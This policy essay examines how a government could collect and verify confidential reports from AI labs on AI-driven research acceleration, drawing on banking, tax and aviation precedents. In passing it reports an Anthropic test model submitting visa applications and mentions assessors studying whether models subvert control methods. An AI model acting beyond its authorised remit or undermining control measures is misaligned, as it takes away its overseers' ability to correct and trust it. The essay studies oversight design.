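Speed is also easy to confuse with useful output. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. One reason for the gap is that people take on extra tasks because AI makes them easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project barely needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

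METR advises labs to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity. A government could also ask labs to withhold AI from randomly chosen projects for a week or two and measure the difference. A lab racing its competitors would resent the lost time, and the detailed results would show a rival which kinds of research AI helps with most.

### Six ways to check a report

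| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | What further secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited definitions | Work booked under the wrong heading | Records that were false from the start | How the lab organises its research |
| Direct access to logs | Totals that don't match the records | Work on computers outside the logs | Experiments, methods and coming models |
| Samples drawn by the examiner | Frequent misclassification | Rare or well-hidden cases | Details of the sampled work |
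| Power and chip purchases | Large amounts of unreported compute | What the compute was for | Sites, suppliers and expansion plans |
| Penalties for false statements | Nothing directly, but they deter lies | Misleading figures that are literally true | Little, unless a case reaches court |
| Protected employee reports | Deception that looks consistent on paper | Whatever staff don't know or won't report | Anything the employee passes on |

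**Definitions and logs.** An auditor who applied the same definitions to every lab could decide whether the ratio in the earlier example should be 20%, 33% or 73%. The auditor would need the lab's logs to confirm the total. To see less of the lab's confidential data, the auditor could write a query, run it on the lab's own computers and take away only the answer. The auditor would still have to confirm that the logs were complete.

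If a lab has misfiled 5% of its computing jobs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one misfiled job. The examiner must draw the sample from a complete list, because a lab that chose the 60 jobs could choose correctly filed ones. A simple random draw would also usually miss one enormous training run among hundreds of thousands of small jobs. Financial auditors solve the same problem with large invoices by giving every dollar, instead of every invoice, an equal chance of selection. Examiners could do this with units of compute, but the sample would then almost certainly include the lab's next big model.

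Examiners can compare a lab's electricity use with the work it reports. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, draws about 140 megawatts at full load. If the electricity meter stays near that level all quarter and the lab has reported work for only 60,000 chips, examiners should ask what the other 40,000 were doing. They can't use the meter to detect whether a lab has reported one kind of work as another, because total power use reveals little about whether the chips were training a model or answering customers.

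Chip makers, cloud companies and utilities could report their sales directly to the government. Tax authorities rely heavily on this kind of check. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, and more than half of the income that nobody else reports. These reports would reveal only a little more about the largest labs, since outsiders already estimate how many chips they use.

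**Penalties.** Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something material to its work is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress could also require a senior executive to sign each report, as chief executives certify company accounts. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew the figure was false, which would be very hard if the form allowed three different answers. The agency also could not give the prosecutor a report it had collected under a CIPSEA pledge.

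**Employees** may know that managers redefined a category the week before filing, or that the lab keeps a second, less flattering estimate. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 forbids labs to punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting serious dangers or violations of the act to the authorities. Neither law clearly protects an employee who tells the government that a lawful figure seems misleading, so a new reporting law should explicitly do so.

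### Outside assessors inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab under agreed rules on what they may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, including compute and training information, so it will let assessors see such material and report their conclusions. Assessors should not own shares in the company.

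The team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. Redactions can still keep much from readers, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of acceleration showed.

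These terms are much better than METR's previous ones. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report. It could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later review based only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic blocked neither review and redacted nothing.

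Assessors who need a company's permission to examine it have reasons to be lenient. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which any company could drop out silently before approving the release of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected these decisions. An examiner with a legal right of entry would depend less on a lab's goodwill.

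OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all organisations that study AI models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. A government could not learn from either project how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

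OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

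Assessors also give thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its data on its own equipment, as Anthropic's arrangement allows.

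### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to AP, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

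Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A lab needs rules about secrets, even with assessors it has invited. But employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, whatever the reason for the firings. The approved list in OpenAI's November programme removes some of that uncertainty, but it also lets the company choose who talks freely.

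A reporting law could authorise any employee to speak privately to a government examiner about the lab's filings. The examiner's duty of secrecy would protect the lab. The authorisation would not protect an employee who sent the same material to a journalist or a rival.

### How sure could an examiner be?

*Frontier AI auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. The paper suggests the lowest level as a starting point for the industry and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

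Existing reviews are far from the top level. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR said it had assumed that many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. A government that planned to slow a lab down based on the lab's own figures would need more assurance, because the lab would have a much stronger motive to deceive it.

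Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "auditing" and "verifying" more confidently than the science supports. Labs don't yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Her warning also applies to acceleration, for which METR could give only a wide range even after weeks inside Anthropic. It applies much less to compute, headcount or the share of AI work that people review, because these are counts of things that happened, and an examiner could certify that a lab had counted them correctly. For acceleration, the examiner should give a range and the reasons for it instead of a certificate.

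## Who should receive the reports, and what may they do with them?

No existing US body suits the whole job. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, understands the figures but increasingly answers to the White House. The statistical agencies protect confidential data well but aren't allowed to act on it. The job would be better split between a small team of examiners, who can question a lab about its own figures, and a separate statistical office, which publishes broad ranges for the industry as a whole. Neither could be fully independent of the President, so each should hold as little data as possible.

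### Five possible recipients

A government recipient needs the security to protect sensitive information, the expertise to understand it, the authority to respond and enough independence to respond impartially, according to Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. None of the obvious candidates has all four:

| Recipient | Secrecy | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
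|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Ordinary business secrecy | Good, but few staff | Weak | Tests models by agreement |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Ordinary business secrecy, stronger for export licences | Good on chips, less on AI research | Weak | Can restrict exports |
| Statistical agency | Very strong | Little on AI | Fairly strong | None over a single lab |
| New regulator | Up to Congress | Would have to recruit | Limited | Up to Congress |
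| Outside body | Depends on contracts | Good | Free of government, less so of labs | Little of its own |

Under the rule proposed in 2024, the reports would have gone to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would also send Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from labs' internal use of their models. But BIS decides which chips American companies may sell abroad, and the government has bargained over those decisions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The bureau's head answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He has faced intense scrutiny since Nvidia removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was close to top officials, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability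 to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). A lab would have reason to hesitate before giving the department its compute figures, although scrutiny is not evidence of favouritism.

Congress could design a new regulator that passes every test except independence. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss the single head of a powerful regulator at will, so a fixed term would not protect the director. Requiring the President to explain a dismissal would add little protection. The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress before the President removes an inspector general, yet President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without notice in January 2025. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. Heads of statistical agencies are vulnerable too. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published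 weak jobs figures.

No existing department seems to want the role. On 3 December the Justice Department announced that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, though it would still prosecute crimes involving AI (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI already tests labs' models, so it would need the least training to read their reports. But its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

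The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November, ABC News reports, two former officials described a looser arrangement in which CAISSI officials would report informally to a White House office. Less than two weeks later the White House fired Cairncross, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

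Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Fist and colleagues want CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, along with 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. They have a point, because a warning is useless unless it reaches someone who can respond. The bigger problem is that the line would be informal. If a law let only CAISSI's staff read the reports, but those staff answered to someone the law didn't mention, labs could not tell who was seeing their figures.

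Fist and colleagues also propose that CAISI place staff inside labs and sign contracts with them, for example to subsidise computing power for safety teams. CAISI would learn a great deal this way, but it would be reluctant to accuse a partner of filing a misleading report.

Meanwhile, the White House is building a reporting system elsewhere. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave the job to Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, which has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Nothing announced so far suggests it will cover research automation.

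The task force has already found it hard to both threaten companies and win their confidence. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, it told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate late notification. In November, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because existing policies might be discouraging reports. Labs would want that protection written into a statute, since officials who changed their minds within a month could do so again.

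### Bodies that already hold companies' secrets

**Bank examiners** are the model for the oversight team that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would send into labs. Examiners work at the largest American banks all year and can read loan files, risk models and board papers. Their findings and ratings are "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the regulator. A bank may share its rating with its directors and, under conditions, its lawyers, but it may not publish it. Examiners can demand changes whenever they find a problem. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it or take it over within 90 days.

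Such a system can fail even when supervisors see the problem. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The automatic rule had not helped, because the bank could leave large losses on unsold bonds out of the capital figures the rule used. A lab's research could likewise speed up without setting off a trigger that measured only its use of agents, so examiners also need to be free to act on their own judgement.

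Information can also leak when examiners move to the companies they regulate. In 2014 a New York Fed employee passed confidential documents to a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs, and Goldman later paid regulators more than $86 million. ARI proposes rotating examiners between labs and restricting moves between the regulator and the companies. That would reduce leaks, but it would also deter some of the few people qualified to do the work.

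**Form PF** is a confidential report that advisers to hedge funds and other private funds have filed with the SEC since 2012. Large hedge fund advisers file every quarter. SEC staff can use the reports to choose which advisers to examine, and they share data with the council of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. The public gets only industry-wide statistics. A 2023 rule added urgent reports, due within 72 hours of events such as a large fund losing a fifth of its value in ten business days.

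Form PF is the closest precedent for using one confidential filing for both supervision and statistics. Its weakness is that it doesn't require filings from firms like Archegos, which invested one family's money. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion. A reporting law for AI could likewise miss a fast-moving lab that spent too little on training to count as a major developer.

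NASA collects safety reports from pilots so that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, never learns who sent most of the reports. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, and United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it, and NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

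When a pilot sends NASA a report, the pilot's name is on a strip that NASA cuts off and returns after its analysts have asked any questions. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes reports without names. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those on with the name attached. Pilots and others have sent more than two million reports. The main weakness is that reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports may only mean that more people are choosing to file them. Also, removing names hides pilots' identities only because there are many pilots. Readers would recognize Lab E from a report about an enormous computing cluster even with its name removed.

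**The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations** (INPO) belongs to the industry it inspects. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident could have put them all out of business. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Plant managers see the full findings and chief executives learn the grades. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read the reports, but the public cannot. A bad grade can raise a company's insurance premiums and embarrass its chief executive in front of other chief executives.

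The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, can't close a plant. It privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that ordered the shutdown in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. AI labs could set up a similar institute, and their engineers would understand each other's logs better than most officials would. But electricity companies mostly served separate areas, so they could show each other their methods without losing customers. AI labs compete for the same customers, so an inspector borrowed from Google would learn the methods Anthropic most wants to keep from its competitors.

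### How officials could misuse the figures

An official who knew that Lab E's research had tripled in speed could buy shares in the lab or its chip supplier. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider-trading law applies to federal officials and members of Congress, but prosecutors may struggle when the information passes through several people. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, an employee of the Medicare agency told a consultant about planned payment cuts, and hedge fund traders profited from the news. An appeals court overturned convictions in 2022, ruling that the agency's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud laws prosecutors had used.

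A reporting law therefore needs its own trading ban, which should also bar anyone who can read the reports from owning shares in AI companies. Bank examiners already face stricter limits than most officials. It is a crime for them to borrow from a bank they examine, except through ordinary credit such as home mortgages and credit cards.

Favours would be harder to detect, since an official could help a lab just by hinting that its main rival had fallen behind. The government also has money at stake. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the government bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. If Michael's system collected labs' compute costs, the Pentagon could use the figures to negotiate its next contracts. Fist and colleagues warn against any regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for instance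 by concentrating power in a few companies.

A supervisor can also use its power over a company to pursue an unrelated political aim. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the head of New York's Department of Financial Services offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if true, this would violate the First Amendment. The same department will house New York's new AI office. A lab under similar pressure might stay quiet, because suing its supervisor could make matters worse. The law should require examiners to record every conversation they have with officials outside their office about a lab, and an inspector general should review the records.

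Spies can steal the reports without the help of a corrupt official. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department was restricting chip sales to China. Whoever receives the labs' reports will attract at least as much interest, and a summary sent to a cabinet member can be easier to steal than the original.

### Why labs can't simply pool the figures themselves

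Labs might prefer to exchange figures through an industry body and give the government only an average, but this would be risky under antitrust law. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what prices they had last quoted to customers. The Supreme Court found this illegal even though the makers had not agreed to fix prices. It clarified in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not automatically illegal. Courts consider how concentrated the industry is and what information the companies exchange. A handful of labs sharing current compute figures would raise concerns on both counts. If each lab knew that no rival was expanding, they could all spend less without fear of falling behind.

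The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument like the one labs could make for a slower race. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe.

Until 2023, the antitrust agencies had guidance on which surveys they would normally not challenge. It was written for health care but widely used elsewhere. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than 25% of any figure. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 28% of the five largest labs' combined compute and Google DeepMind had 26%. A survey of that total would therefore have broken the 25% limit even if it met the other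 conditions.

A lab that reports separately to the government makes no agreement with its rivals. If the government wants labs to discuss figures together, section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets it sponsor an agreement and gives companies that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would work. Section 708 has no expiry date, unlike the power to compel reports. Kolt and colleagues propose a safer exchange, in which labs that contribute information receive reports about risks and safeguards, while commercially sensitive details of development go only to the government.

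### Two offices with different questions

A new law could divide the work between an examination office and a statistical office. The examiners would collect figures such as compute use and the share of AI work that people review, which they can check against a lab's records. They could question the lab, inspect its logs and warn senior officials. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, so examining five labs every quarter would take roughly a dozen people.

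The statisticians would ask for judgements that nobody can check, such as how much AI speeds up a lab's research and what share of tasks AI will do six months from now. They would promise, under CIPSEA, never to pass a lab's answers to the examiners. The Census Bureau could host the statisticians.

The examiners could give figures to the statisticians, but not the reverse. Tax law provides a precedent, since the Internal Revenue Service gives the Census Bureau information from companies' tax returns, but the bureau may not give the tax collectors the answers to its surveys. Keeping the two groups separate would also let officials check their measurements. If the examiners' figures showed little change while the average acceleration reported by the statisticians doubled, officials would know that their measurements were missing something, though not at which lab.

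The weakness is that the same lawyers might review both forms and make the answers match. Some labs would probably answer the statisticians more candidly because they have less to fear from them, but it would take several rounds to find out whether they do. If the two sets of answers never differed, Congress could drop the statistical survey and keep only the published bands.

### One figure from the lab's books to deletion

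Suppose the law requires each lab to report what share of its compute for running models (not training them) is used by its internal AI agents. Lab E's agents used 8 of 40 units, or 20%, in the last quarter of the year, and 21 of 60, or 35%, in the next quarter. The numbers and deadlines in this example are invented.

| Step | What happens to the 35% | Precedent | New suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
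| Lab's books | Lab E calculates it from its computing logs | ARI proposes a similar measure, but no law requires it | Leaving out training compute |
| Filing | Rough figure by 14 April, certified by 31 May | Form PF's quarterly reports | Two deadlines; logs stay at the lab |
| Access | Three examiners and their director can open it | Tax law's records of who receives returns | A list of named people for each lab |
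| Alert | It is above 30% and has risen by more than 10 points | Bank capital limits; Form PF's urgent reports | Both triggers |
| Statistics | The statisticians receive a copy | Tax data sent to the Census Bureau | Applying the one-way rule to labs |
| Publication | The average appears in a band of 10% to 20% | Ranges for secret national-security orders | Using a band for AI agents |
| Deletion | Examiners' notes go after two years, the 35% after five | The EU AI Act's duty to delete data | The timetable |

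All the labs should calculate the share by the same rules. When an agent starts another agent, the compute used by both should count, but the experiments they launch belong under a separate heading. The share can also stay flat while agents use more compute. If the compute used by Lab E's agents tripled from 8 units to 24 while the lab's total tripled from 40 to 120, the share would stay at 20%. Examiners should check the logs for that growth when they visit, so that the amounts don't have to be stored in a government file.

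Lab E enters the 35% on a computer with no internet connection. The system records every time someone opens the file. The office publishes a yearly count of outside requests, as Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation already does for tax records.

The alert requires the director to notify a few officials named in the law, in writing and within two business days. The notice identifies Lab E and the trigger but leaves out the 35%. Examiners then visit the lab to find out what the agents are doing. The agents may be handling routine software maintenance, or they may have begun to choose experiments that nobody reviews. The examiners could require monthly reports, or ask CAISSI to test the lab's newest model without showing CAISSI the filing, or both. An order for the lab to slow down would need a separate legal power and better evidence than one percentage.

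The triggers should be public so that labs know the rules. A lab could then avoid an alert by holding its share at 29%, so a fast rise also counts, and examiners should visit some labs that haven't set off an alert. A House bill described by Fist and colleagues would instead require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI development. That could catch a danger before any agent uses much compute, but the lab would have to judge when its model had shown this ability.

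After Lab E certifies the figure, the examiners send the statisticians a copy. If the other four labs report 12%, 10%, 8% and 5% in both quarters, the average rises from 11% to 14%. The published band stays at 10% to 20%, so the public doesn't learn about Lab E's jump. Publishing exact averages would have let the other labs detect it.

The law needs a separate clause on deletion, because federal agencies normally need the National Archives' approval to destroy records. The clause should cover backups and the statisticians' copy, and it should suspend deletion while the file is needed for a court case or investigation. It should also require the office to tell Lab E in writing when the 35% figure has been deleted.
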